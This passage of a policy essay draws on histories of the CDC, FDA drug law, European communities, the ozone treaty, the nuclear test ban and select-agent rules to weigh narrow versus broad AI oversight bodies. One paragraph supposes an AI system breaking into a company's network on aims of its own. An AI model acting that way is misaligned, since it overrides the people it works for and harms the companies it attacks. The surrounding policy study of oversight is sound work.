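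They were also careful not to alarm existing institutions, assuring readers in the same CDC bulletin that the laboratories would not duplicate those of the National Institute of Health and that the training courses would not intrude on schools of public health.

Mountin needed no new law for any of this. The Public Health Service Act of 1944 already let the service conduct research and investigations and help states prevent and control disease, as Sekar (2024) explains in *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)*, a history for the Congressional Research Service. The service then created the center administratively. Sekar quotes Etheridge's book as saying that it "had all the authority it needed" and lacked only money, which Congress supplied. Thacker and colleagues refer to "legislation that created the CDC", but Sekar documents the administrative route in more detail. Sekar adds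 that even now no single statute defines the agency's mission and structure.

The center was expanding under legal authority that Congress had granted two years earlier. The AI equivalent would be a law that let a government department investigate any serious danger from AI and help control it, followed by a small office in that department to deal with hacking. Advocates who had won such a law would already have much of what a general-first campaign asks for.

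Still, the center needed more than legal powers to investigate outbreaks. It inherited trained staff, laboratories and working relationships with 15 state health departments from the malaria office. Without this transfer of capacity, the powers in the 1944 Act might have gone unused for longer.

### Germ warfare and the disease detectives

Mountin wanted more than a center for tropical and animal-borne diseases. In Etheridge's account, the center had to become one for epidemiology, the study of how and why diseases spread through groups of people, to survive. Medical epidemiologists were scarce, and Alexander Langmuir did not arrive from Johns Hopkins University to lead the work until 1949. Within months he started a national programme of disease surveillance, continuously collecting case reports, analysing them and sending the results to people who could act on them. The surveillance confirmed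 his suspicion that malaria, still the largest item in the center's budget, had long since disappeared.

The center's longtime staff can't have been entirely surprised, because their own bulletin had reported in 1946 that only one area of the country, around the Santee-Cooper reservoir in South Carolina, still had notable malaria, and that cases were falling there too. The spraying continued anyway, which fits James Q. Wilson's point that agencies prefer to keep doing what they already do. It took a newcomer with different training to change the center's direction.

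The Korean War began in 1950 and brought fears of biological attack. Langmuir knew more about that subject than anyone else in the Public Health Service, and he saw an opportunity to argue for a corps of epidemiologists who would watch for enemy germs and deal with ordinary outbreaks. The Epidemic Intelligence Service took its first class of 22 physicians and a sanitary engineer in 1951. They pledged to go wherever the center sent them for two years.

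Langmuir used the government's fear of biological attack to fund a corps that could also investigate other outbreaks. This is the closest the CDC's history comes to a deliberate narrow-first strategy. It worked because the same skills apply whatever the cause. When people in a town fall ill, nobody knows at first whether the cause is a weapon, contaminated food or a new virus. Investigators count the cases, work out who fell ill, when and where, and look for what those people had in common. To recognise a biological attack, they have to be able to distinguish it from the other possible causes.

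States often asked the officers to help with ordinary outbreaks, and each one was also practice for their defence job of detecting an attack. In an AI testing office that had to choose between hacking tests and loss-of-control tests, the second task would help the first only if the two shared methods.

Even with the new corps, the center might not have lasted. Emory University gave it land for a headquarters in 1947, but construction did not begin for more than ten years. Congress supported the center more than its parent agency, the Public Health Service, which was preoccupied with the fast-growing National Institutes of Health and showed little interest in the center.

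Etheridge credits two crises with securing the center's survival. In April 1955 some children who had just received the new Salk polio vaccine came down with polio, and the government halted the vaccination programme. The Surgeon General turned to Langmuir, whose young officers traced the cases within days to a single manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories (Schultz and Schaffner, 2015, *Alexander Duncan Langmuir*). About 80 per cent of the reported cases came from a product that made up 10 per cent of the vaccine supply. Two years later the center used the same methods to track an influenza pandemic.

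Luck and preparation both played a part in this. Langmuir had been asking for a national polio surveillance unit before the crisis, and when it came he had a plan and trained people. If the crisis had come in 1949, before the corps existed, someone else might have handled the response.

### Growth by transfer

From 1957 the center grew mostly by taking over existing programmes. The venereal disease division came first, with a larger budget than the center's. It brought a system of grants to the states and a corps of public health advisers, who later managed much of the agency. The tuberculosis programme followed in 1960 and the foreign quarantine service in 1967. The center soon moved many of the quarantine positions to other work, because surveillance overseas had become a better way to keep diseases out. The center's budget reached $20 million in 1960 and $45 million by the end of the decade.

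The CDC's role also expanded mainly through its parent department's legal powers. Reorganisation plans in 1953 and 1966 let the department's secretary move functions between units without a new law for each move. New legislation mattered for vaccination, because in 1962 Congress created a grant programme for community vaccination against polio and three other diseases, and the center ran it.

Much of this growth came from moving existing programmes into the CDC, without the kind of broadening that matters for AI, which is covering dangers the government had previously ignored. The tuberculosis programme, for example, was already running in Washington before it moved to Atlanta. An AI office could expand in the same way only if other offices were already working on the hazards it didn't cover, and few offices anywhere currently have a programme on loss of control to transfer.

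When the center took over the venereal disease division, it also took over the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service had been observing Black men with untreated syphilis since 1932. The study continued under the center long after penicillin had become an effective treatment, and ended only in 1972, when the press exposed it.

Work on diseases that don't spread from person to person was a more genuine extension of the center's role. Its directors had assigned staff to study cancer, malnutrition and family planning as early as the 1950s, but its official mandate did not clearly mention such work until 1970, the year the agency dropped "Communicable" from its name and became the Center for Disease Control. During the 1970s it added programmes on smoking, lead poisoning and safety at work. Its investigators helped to link vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, to liver cancer, using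 the same comparisons of sick and healthy people that had worked for infections.

The center's original subject, infectious disease, was also becoming a smaller share of the country's health problems. Over the twentieth century, chronic diseases and injuries overtook infections as the main causes of death in the United States. In 1978 a committee of outside experts and members of the public, convened by the director, William Foege, recommended that the center lead the federal government's work on preventing disease of every kind. A reorganisation in 1980 made this role official and changed "Center" to "Centers" in the agency's name. Congress added "and Prevention" in 1992 but let the agency keep the abbreviation "CDC".

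The table counts from the founding of the malaria office.

| Widening | Date | Years after 1942 | What did most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typhus and dengue | By 1945 | Up to 3 | Skill in killing insects and rats |
| Most communicable diseases | 1946 | 4 | The end of the war programme, Mountin, the 1944 Act |
| Epidemic Intelligence Service | 1951 | 9 | Langmuir, fear of germ warfare |
| National tracking of polio and influenza | 1955–57 | 13–15 | Two crises, with trained staff ready |
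| Venereal disease and tuberculosis | 1957–60 | 15–18 | Transfers within the parent department |
| Non-communicable conditions in the official mandate | 1970 | 28 | Skill in epidemiology, changing causes of death |
| Prevention and health promotion in general | 1980 | 38 | Foege's review, the department's power to reorganise |

The 4-year and 28-year figures matter most for AI strategy. Going from malaria to other infections is like going from hacking to bioweapons, because the hazard is new but the basic pattern (a germ, or a malicious user) is the same. Going from infections to cancer is more like going from misuse to misalignment, because the basic pattern changes too. That step formally took 28 years and in practice perhaps ten or fifteen, which is still slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a decade.

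The advantage of a broad agency became clear in 1981, when the CDC received its first reports of the disease now called AIDS. Nobody had anticipated the disease, but the CDC could start investigating without a new mandate, although funding came more slowly. Its HIV prevention budget was $200,000 in the 1981 financial year and passed $300 million only in 1988, after the epidemic had spread widely.

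### Did the malaria programme end malaria?

In its account of its origins, the CDC says that it oversaw a national eradication programme and that malaria was eliminated from the United States in 1951. Historians are less sure that the programme deserves the credit. In *Malaria: Poverty, Race, and Public Health in the United States*, Margaret Humphreys argued that the parasite ran out of hosts because people had moved off the malarial land. *Book Review 314* (2014), a reader's summary of the book, says that "the disease won" even though malaria disappeared.

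Other explanations compete with hers. *Swat That Mosquito* (Kitchens, 2012) reports that infection rates in the Southeast fell from over 30 per cent to nearly zero between 1930 and 1950, and lists public works, new insecticides and the migration of poor rural people as possible causes. *How four once common diseases were eliminated from the American South* (2009) weighs public health campaigns against growing prosperity.

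The timing weakens the case for crediting DDT in particular. The Nation's *Don't Blame Environmentalists for Malaria* notes that the Public Health Service was already calling malaria a "diminishing menace" in 1928. The article credits the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency, with eliminating the remaining pockets by draining swamps and bringing electricity, which helped people live in well-screened houses. One CDC physician said of the later spraying campaign, "we kicked a dying dog". But the spraying was also meant to keep returning soldiers from reintroducing malaria, and it could succeed at that without having ended the original epidemic.

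The doubt doesn't undermine the precedent, since the center's reputation came mainly from polio and influenza. Malaria gave it staff and money that would soon be free for other work. An office for AI-aided hacking is unlikely to be in that position. Its founding problem will probably grow, and its director will be able to say truthfully that no one can be spared for anything else. One of the strongest forces behind the CDC's first big expansion in scope would then discourage the office from expanding.

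### What Congress and the White House could still stop

For decades the CDC had few opponents because hardly anyone, as Etheridge puts it, objected to "the pursuit of germs". That changed as it took on subjects Americans disagreed about. The CDC set up a branch to study violence in 1983 and a centre for injury prevention in 1992, and by the mid-1990s critics saw political bias in its research on guns. In 1996 Congress added a clause to the agency's annual funding, commonly known as the Dickey Amendment, barring the use of injury prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control".

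The clause does not mention research. Sekar reports that CDC officials later told government auditors they had read it as a ban on advocacy. But Congress had also cut the agency's budget by the amount the agency had been spending on gun research, and the officials learned that more cuts could follow, so they limited that research. Starting only in the 2020 financial year, after several mass shootings, Congress provided $12.5 million a year for research on gun injuries and deaths. The clause stayed in place, and members of both parties defended it as a "guardrail".

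The new money came 23 years after the restriction, although the CDC's mandate covered injuries the whole time. Opponents of an expanding AI body could also restrict it without repealing anything. They could add a sentence to a spending bill forbidding it to test models that companies use only internally, and cut the budget for those tests as a warning.

More recently the damage has been much wider. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed thousands of employees across the federal health agencies. ABC News' *Here's the Extent of the Fallout From Trump's HHS Purge* (2025) describes a confused weekend in which some staff received notices and others waited for firings that never came. Members of the Epidemic Intelligence Service were among those affected. CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency* later reported a union-backed analysis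 that put the CDC's staff about 30 per cent below the previous spring's level.

By August 2026, Congress was still funding CDC programmes on Alzheimer's disease, drowning and rape prevention, but they lacked the staff to function. The Associated Press called them "zombie programs" (*CDC Has Zombie Programs*, 2026), and Democrats called the situation illegal. The same month, a new director, Erica Schwartz, promised to address understaffing and burnout (ABC News, *New CDC director acknowledges agency problems in first large staff meeting*, 2026). In October, Heckman reported that a hiring plan was nearly finished, though employees had heard similar messages since March (*CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff*, 2026). Six days later, the deputy director resigned after four months in the job (WFSU News, *CDC deputy director resigns as the agency faces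 mounting criticism*, 2026).

All three of those stalled programmes belong to the broader mission that the agency acquired after 1970. But the 2025 dismissals also unsettled its core corps of disease detectives, so the episode does not establish that broadening made the agency fragile. It does suggest that a mandate is not enough. An AI office could have loss of control in its statute, and money from Congress to work on it, and still have no staff to do the work.

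The flexibility that helped the CDC grow may also be a weakness. The department's leaders could enlarge the agency without asking Congress, and leaders with different aims have similar freedom to reorganize it. Some reformers want Congress to define the CDC's mission in law. That might protect the agency better, but a detailed statute in 1946 would probably have described a body that fought insect-borne disease, and Langmuir would have had more trouble hiring investigators for other diseases.

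### What an AI body would need

The Communicable Disease Center could broaden its work by internal order in 1946 because its parent agency had general powers. An AI office could do the same if its parent department may already investigate any serious AI danger, but not if the office's only authority is a statute on hacking. Advocates should therefore check the parent department's legal powers before settling for a narrow office, since those powers might matter more than the wording of the office's own mandate.

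It would also need to start with a skill that works before anyone knows the cause of a problem. Investigating incidents is such a skill, but testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is not, because the testers decide in advance what to look for. When an AI system breaks into a company's network, the first investigators may not know whether a criminal directed it, a careless employee gave it too much access, or the system acted on aims of its own. A team that can tell these apart has to understand misalignment, even if its founders were thinking only of criminals. By this reasoning, an incident-response corps justified by cybersecurity resembles the Epidemic Intelligence Service more closely than a testing office does.

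Hiring would matter as much as the choice of task. The center had engineers but needed epidemiologists, so it brought in Langmuir, who recruited young physicians and gave them real outbreaks to work on. To broaden its work, a hacking office that had hired only security specialists would need a leader who wanted to hire from other fields and the budget to do it.

The hardest condition to reproduce would be the states' willingness to invite the CDC in. The CDC is not primarily a regulator, and its early investigators went where state health departments asked them to go. The states got free expert help and kept control of their own programmes, so they had little reason to resist when the CDC extended that help to another disease. An AI company whose model has caused damage may not want the government to see its records. An AI corps would therefore need a legal right to enter companies and inspect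 their records, and the companies would have a reason to fight each extension of that right.

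## Other narrow bodies that broadened: drug safety, coal and steel, ozone

The CDC could widen its work because its parent agency already had general powers. Three other cases began with something narrower: a US vaccine licensing law, a Western European treaty on coal and steel, and an agreement on gases that damage the ozone layer. Broader rules followed in all three, but the officials who licensed vaccines and the authority that ran coal and steel kept roughly their original jobs for decades while lawmakers created broader systems alongside them. Only the ozone agreement itself expanded to cover a different kind of harm.

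### A strong law for vaccines, a weak one for everything else

In the autumn of 1901, 13 children in St. Louis died after doctors gave them diphtheria antitoxin that contained tetanus toxin. The city's health department had drawn the serum from an infected horse and had not tested it. In Camden, New Jersey, about 80 people developed tetanus after smallpox vaccinations, and 11 died. The following summer, Congress passed the Biologics Control Act, which banned the sale of vaccines, serums and antitoxins across state lines unless the Public Health Service had licensed the place that made them.

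The large manufacturers wanted this law because cities and states already made some of these products, and after the deaths seemed likely to make more and drive the companies out of business. Congress was generally hostile to regulation, but it approved the bill without a hearing, a floor debate or a recorded vote. Several small producers then closed because they could not pass inspection, and the large ones probably did not mind.

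The Act also covered any "analogous product", so officials could have extended it to many other medicines, but they mostly chose not to. They believed they had no power to refuse a licence to a product that was safe but useless, and they did not want worthless remedies to carry a government licence number. Some years later they decided that they could refuse such products, but they kept reading the law narrowly, apparently because they had come to dislike regulatory work. They were inventive with the products they did regulate, setting potency standards and checking batches before release, although the Act mentioned neither. An AI office with a vaguely worded mandate might likewise get steadily better at its first task and leave the rest of its mandate unused.

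The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 covered far more products but gave officials much less power over them. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* explains that the Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), could seize adulterated or misbranded goods that had crossed state lines. Makers had to name 11 dangerous ingredients, such as opium, on the label. But they did not have to test anything, and the government could act only once a product was on sale.

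Even false medical claims were hard to stop. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law covered only false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity, so it did not forbid the label "Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer". Congress responded by banning false medical claims, but only where the seller intended to defraud. In the 1930s the FDA tried to use this ban against Banbar, a horsetail extract that diabetics were taking in place of insulin. The maker produced grateful letters from customers, and officials produced death certificates for the same customers. The FDA still lost, because the maker could argue that the letters had convinced him Banbar worked.

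American drug regulation is therefore not a clear precedent for starting with narrow institutions. The vaccine law covered a narrow range of hazards but gave regulators strong powers. The modern FDA grew out of the 1906 law, which had broad coverage but weak powers. This is only one case, but if anything it supports starting with wide coverage and adding powers later.

### The 1938 act and its missing clause

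In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, asked the FDA's chief whether the 1906 law was adequate. The chief said it was not, and a small group then wrote a replacement. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by Cavers, a law professor in the group, credits FDA officials with most of the ideas. The bill reached the Senate in June 1933, and Congress took five years and a day to pass it.

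Drug makers opposed the bill, and so did newspapers, which feared losing advertising revenue. Apple growers objected to binding limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticide sprays left on fruit. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of advertising, and won. President Franklin Roosevelt supported the bill without much energy. Cavers thought that some law was always likely to pass, and that the main danger was that it would lack the provisions that mattered.

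Then, in autumn 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug for infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and had checked the mixture only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. More than 100 people died. The FDA recovered nearly all the remaining stock, but its only legal ground was that the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

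Under the 1938 act, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The agency had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180, and if it did not object, the company could go ahead. The act also extended the FDA's authority to cosmetics and medical devices, authorised factory inspections, and removed the need to prove fraud, but the check before sale was the largest change. In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2007) treats the difference between acting before and after a sale as crucial. Few agencies can keep a product off the market until they have reviewed it, and one that can has influence over research, advertising and medical practice that its budget alone would never give it.

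The drafters had written most of this law years before the deaths, but they had not included a check before sale. Cavers explains that they were told to repair the old law within its framework, in which the FDA policed products after they reached the market. He did not think Congress would have accepted a licensing system. He also thought it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the check before sale as a separate measure before the end of 1937, and Congress added a fuller version to the main bill.

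Carpenter's finished book gives the agency a larger part in this. According to a former FDA employee who reviewed it for the magazine Asterisk, the FDA had been seeking the power to approve drugs for some time before 1937. The deaths got limited news coverage until a report that the Agriculture Department helped to write described how one young girl had died. The claim that the FDA had long sought this power seems to conflict with Cavers's account, but both could be right if officials wanted the power and left it out of the bill because they expected to lose. Cavers is the better source on what the drafts contained, because he helped to write them.

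### Thalidomide

The next widening began in 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on what drug companies charged. A former company executive remarked that some of the products did not work. Kefauver's 1961 bill would have given the FDA more control over drug trials, as the agency's historian John Swann recounts in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed the bill, and the White House did not support it at first.

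Meanwhile a company had applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to a newly hired medical officer, Frances Kelsey, who found the evidence weak and sent it back before the 60 days ran out. She kept asking for better data despite considerable pressure from the company. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. American newspapers barely covered this until July 1962, when Kefauver's staff leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post* to rescue the bill. Congress passed it unanimously in October.

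The 1962 amendments required the FDA to explicitly approve a new drug, whereas before, a drug was approved if the agency didn't object. Companies had to show that a drug worked, with evidence from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. The FDA could set manufacturing standards and order drugs off the market, and people in trials had to give informed consent. The agency also gained control of prescription drug advertising, which it had failed to win in 1938.

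Little of this had to do with thalidomide. *New Rules for New Drugs* points out that nobody had questioned whether the drug worked. The 1938 law had already kept it off the American market, though it hadn't stopped the company from giving samples to more than 1,000 doctors in a supposed trial. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who think that the tests companies ran under the 1962 rules would probably have missed the birth defects. The new clause in 1938 had closely matched the disaster that preceded it, but in 1962 the scandal won votes for a larger bill that was already waiting, much of it drawn from Kefauver's hearings. Similarly, an attack with a pathogen that an AI model had helped design could help pass a bill that also covered loss of control, provided that someone had already written one.

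Carpenter (2004), in *Gatekeeping and the FDA's Role in Human Subjects Protection*, reports evidence that many ideas in the 1963 drug-trial rules came from the FDA's own Bureau of Medicine in the late 1940s and 1950s. The agency began issuing trial rules before the 1962 law passed, under authority it had held since 1938 but had never used in this way.

By 1971 the FDA also required an ethics board to approve every study of an experimental drug, three years before Congress passed its own law on review boards. This counts as broadening in the full sense because protecting volunteers from researchers is a different job from protecting customers from bad medicine. The FDA's power to block drugs made this possible, since a researcher who ignored its rules would lose the business of companies that needed its approval. An AI office that runs voluntary tests and can't block anything has no similar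 way to enforce new rules.

Some extensions of the FDA's authority did not need a scandal. After congressional hearings in the early 1950s, the agency gained tighter control over pesticide residues in 1954, food additives in 1958 and colour additives in 1960. But the main extensions came slowly. It took 36 years to go from licensing vaccines to checking the safety of all new drugs, and another 24 to require proof that they worked.

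### Coal, steel and the treaty next to it

The European Coal and Steel Community led to broader institutions much faster. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty that put their coal and steel industries under a joint High Authority. The Authority could tax production, fine companies and, in a crisis, limit output. The Community's founders hoped that shared control of the materials for making weapons would help prevent another war between France and Germany.

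The attempt at a second step failed. In May 1952 the same six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, with a common army that would include German soldiers. Four of them had ratified it by August 1954, when the French National Assembly blocked it. The plan dated from the first months of the Korean War, when a Soviet attack on Western Europe seemed possible. By the time of the vote, Stalin was dead, the fighting in Korea had stopped, and the alarm that produced the treaty had faded. Spillover did not help either, because running coal mines jointly created no practical need for a joint army.

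In 1955 the six governments tried again. Jean Monnet, who had devised the coal and steel plan and served as the High Authority's first president, wanted to integrate one more sector, atomic energy. The Dutch foreign minister, Johan Willem Beyen, wanted a common market for the whole economy, which Monnet thought too ambitious. The governments agreed to both, partly because the French were keener on atomic energy and the Germans on trade. In March 1957 they signed separate treaties in Rome creating the European Economic Community and Euratom.

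The Economic Community became the core of today's European Union, while Euratom still deals only with nuclear energy. The comparison is unusually close because the two bodies had the same members, started on the same day and had very similar institutions. Each treaty also had a clause that let the governments, if unanimous, add powers the treaty had left out, as long as these served that Community's objectives. In the 1970s the Economic Community's members relied partly on this clause to start passing environmental laws, although their treaty did not mention the environment. Euratom's objectives all concerned nuclear energy, so the clause could not broaden its work much. Its work grew within that field but never spread to coal, gas or wind. In 2002 the European Court of Justice confirmed that Euratom's powers extended to the safety of nuclear installations, and common safety rules followed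 in 2009.

Euratom also lacked the push from interest groups that Haas described. Exporters gained from lower tariffs and French farmers gained from guaranteed prices, so organised groups wanted the Economic Community to do more. Few people wanted the same of Euratom. France meant to keep control of its own nuclear programme, which included a bomb, while other members preferred to buy American reactors, and cheap oil made nuclear power less urgent.

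The Coal and Steel Community, often cited as proof that starting narrow works, did help lead to the Rome treaties, but its High Authority never got a wider mandate. Pierre Uri, a High Authority official, wrote much of the report behind the treaties, and the new communities shared the older one's court and parliamentary assembly. Six years of working together must also have made a larger treaty easier to imagine. But the governments negotiated a separate general treaty, and the original one stayed with coal and steel until it expired in 2002. The sector-by-sector option stalled when the governments were choosing what to do next.

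For AI, the equivalent would be a hacking office that performs well, stays limited to hacking, and gives legislators enough confidence to create a general regulator alongside it. That would be a good outcome for advocates of general oversight, but it would require a second campaign.

### Ozone: a treaty with a way to grow

The Vienna Convention of 1985 asked countries to study the ozone layer and share what they learned. It did not limit any gas, but it set out how members could add binding agreements, called protocols. Two months later British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It covered eight substances: five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Developed countries were to halve their use of the CFCs by the end of the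 century.

The protocol can change in two ways, and the difference between them explains a lot about its growth.

An adjustment tightens the timetable for a gas already on the list. If the members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, so long as it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the rest. The decision binds every member, even one that voted against it, six months after the official notice. No parliament has to ratify it. In 1990 the members used this procedure to turn the planned halving of CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996.

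An amendment adds a new chemical or a new kind of duty. Members can adopt one by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. The first amendment, also adopted in 1990, added more ozone-depleting chemicals, such as the solvent carbon tetrachloride, and created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

The protocol's members took three years to add more substances that damage the ozone layer, but 29 years to add substances that cause a different harm. Many companies had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which leave the ozone layer alone but warm the climate, often thousands of times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. India, China and several Gulf states argued for years that HFCs therefore belonged under the climate treaty. Supporters of adding them replied that the protocol had created the market for HFCs and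 should therefore cover them. In October 2016, in Kigali, the members agreed to an amendment under which countries will cut their use of HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent, with the last countries doing so by 2047.

Chatham House, a British policy institute, cites the Kigali Amendment as a reason to draft agreements before a crisis. It argues that a US-led text, ready years before governments were willing to sign, made the final agreement faster. This is plausible, but agreement was still slow. Small island states proposed an amendment in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon put forward their own, yet agreement took seven years. By 2015 there were four rival proposals, and negotiators settled the hardest part, separate timetables for different groups of developing countries, only at the end. The early drafts probably saved time on the basic design, a list of gases and a series of percentage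 cuts, but nobody can say how much, because the same negotiation cannot be observed without them.

Chatham House draws on this to advise governments working on AI to settle a draft's scope and main duties in advance, build the rest in parts that they can fit to whatever crisis arrives, and rely on existing enforcement bodies. It also notes that informal talks at the ozone meetings let countries try out positions without committing to them.

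HFCs were manageable because the new hazard came from familiar equipment. The same chemical companies made the gases, the same refrigerators and air conditioners leaked them, and the same officials, expert panels and fund could handle the change. This is encouraging for narrow AI bodies, because misuse and misalignment also involve the same models and few companies.

### Which causes mattered

According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars of regulation commonly say that new laws follow crises. These cases partly support that view. The two that failed or stayed narrow are as informative as the others.

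| Step | Years since the founding law or treaty | Disaster or alarm | Text ready in advance | Built-in way to widen | Organised groups that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check on new drugs, 1938 | 32 (from 1906) | Yes | Most of the law, but not this clause | No | Few |
| Proof that drugs work, 1962 | 56 (from 1906) | Yes, mostly abroad | Yes | No | Few |
| Defence community, rejected in 1954 | 3 | Yes, but it had faded | Yes | No | Few |
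| Economic Community, 1957 | 6 | No | No | No | Exporters and farmers |
| Euratom beyond nuclear energy | Never | No | No | Only within its objectives | Few |
| HFCs, 2016 | 29 (from 1987) | No | Yes | Yes | Makers of newer refrigerants |

The defence community shows that a prepared text was not enough on its own, and Euratom shows the same of a procedure for widening. Each of the four successes had either a recent disaster or organised groups that stood to gain. The drug industry mostly opposed the new powers in 1938 and 1962, and it took deaths or deformed babies to overcome that opposition. The common market and the Kigali Amendment needed no such event because enough businesses wanted them. Six famous cases are too few to prove this pattern, and a table leaves out many smaller causes, but the pattern agrees with what Haas eventually concluded about Europe.

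AI advocates can write a draft themselves and ask for a clause like the ozone treaty's, such as one that lets an office add a hazard to its list after a public finding and a vote. They can't count on a disaster coming early enough to help. The remaining task is to find companies that would gain from regulation. The vaccine makers of 1902 are a promising precedent in one respect, because they asked for strict licensing to protect their market. But the law they got suited them, and the officials who enforced it left most other medicines alone for the next 70 years.

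## Narrow missions that stayed fixed or lapsed: nuclear tests, listed pathogens, chemical plants

Unlike the officials who licensed vaccines, people in three other cases spent years trying to widen a narrow measure and failed. A 1963 treaty stopped most nuclear fallout but not nuclear testing, American rules on dangerous germs still depend on a list of named germs, and a programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists ended in 2023. These cases count against starting narrow only to the extent that a broader measure was available, because otherwise supporters gave up nothing by accepting the narrow one.

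### Nuclear tests: less fallout, as many explosions

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. The protest movement that followed was largely about fallout. In St. Louis, scientists and volunteers collected baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance that children were getting from milk.

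Diplomats wanted a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks in 1958 and stopped testing while they negotiated, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The hardest problem was verification. Instruments could detect an explosion in the air from far away but could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors. By early 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union was offering at most three.

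The two sides did not close the gap. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. In the preamble, they promised to keep negotiating to end all tests "for all time".

| | Explosions to the end of 1963 | Explosions from 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 350 | about 680 |
| Soviet Union | about 220 | about 490 |
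| Britain | 23 | 22 |
| Total | about 590 | about 1,200 |

The three countries set off about 32 explosions a year before the treaty, or about 38 if the pause of nearly three years is excluded, and about 41 a year from 1964 to 1992, when the last of them stopped. So the treaty hardly changed how much they tested, and mainly moved the tests underground. It did reduce the hazard it was meant to address, because strontium levels in milk fell, although France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

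Critics of the treaty argue that ending the fallout also ended the public pressure for a full ban. The historian Paul Boyer noted that 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did in 1964. Boyer gave several reasons, including the Vietnam War, which drew activists away. But the big American build-up in Vietnam came in 1965, so the war cannot explain much of the earlier drop. Relief after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a better rival explanation. The treaty probably contributed, but nobody can say how much.

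The treaty also strengthened the people who wanted to keep testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only on certain conditions, including a vigorous programme of underground tests and well-funded weapons laboratories. President John F. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The laboratories could then cite this promise whenever someone proposed a full ban.

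Several governments tried to complete the ban on nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. President Jimmy Carter reopened talks on a full ban in 1977 and made progress on inspections, but the weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs resisted. Relations with Moscow collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Ronald Reagan's administration dropped the talks.

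In 1991 a group of countries without nuclear weapons tried to amend the 1963 treaty to cover underground tests. An amendment needed a majority of the members, including all three original signatories, and two of those three, the United States and Britain, opposed it. The ozone treaty, by contrast, let a two-thirds majority tighten its limits for all members.

The full ban came in 1996 as a separate treaty, 33 years after the partial one and after the Cold War had ended. It can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, when it got 48 of the 67 votes it needed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt have not ratified it either, so it is still not in force.

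Most countries have behaved as if it were. Through 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century. That restraint may not last. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, though the energy secretary said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

The partial ban that Kennedy signed in 1963 displaced very little at the time, because a full ban was probably not possible. The two sides still disagreed about inspections, and a Senate that listened to the Joint Chiefs was unlikely to give a full ban the two-thirds vote it needed. The best chance had come in the spring of 1960, when negotiators were close to banning all but the smaller underground tests. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris fell apart.

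Any harm from the partial ban came later. Seismologists got much better at telling explosions from earthquakes, which weakened the main technical objection to a full ban, but by then there was little public demand for one. Serious talks did not resume for 14 years.

For AI, the nearest parallel is a law that covers only released models. People would see fewer harmful products and might conclude that the problem was under control, while companies went on building and using their most dangerous models internally. Starting with deepfakes is risky for the same reason. Like fallout, they are the part of the problem the public can see, so a successful law against them could give people less reason to care about the rest.

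### Dangerous germs: rules tied to a list

In 1995 an alleged white supremacist in the United States illegally obtained three vials of an inactivated form of the bacterium that causes plague. Possessing it was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with mail fraud. According to the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), Congress then passed a 1996 law requiring the health department to list dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents, and regulate their transfer. The rules did not cover a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it.

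In October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax, and five people died. Congress then extended the rules to possession and use. Laboratories now have to register and accept inspections, the FBI checks everyone who will have access, and violators can go to prison. This large increase in powers came within six years and, like the American drug laws, followed deaths.

But it did not change the basis of the rules. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the health secretary to "establish and maintain a list", and the programme's inspectors have authority over the agents and toxins on it. Officials can add organisms and must review the list at least every two years.

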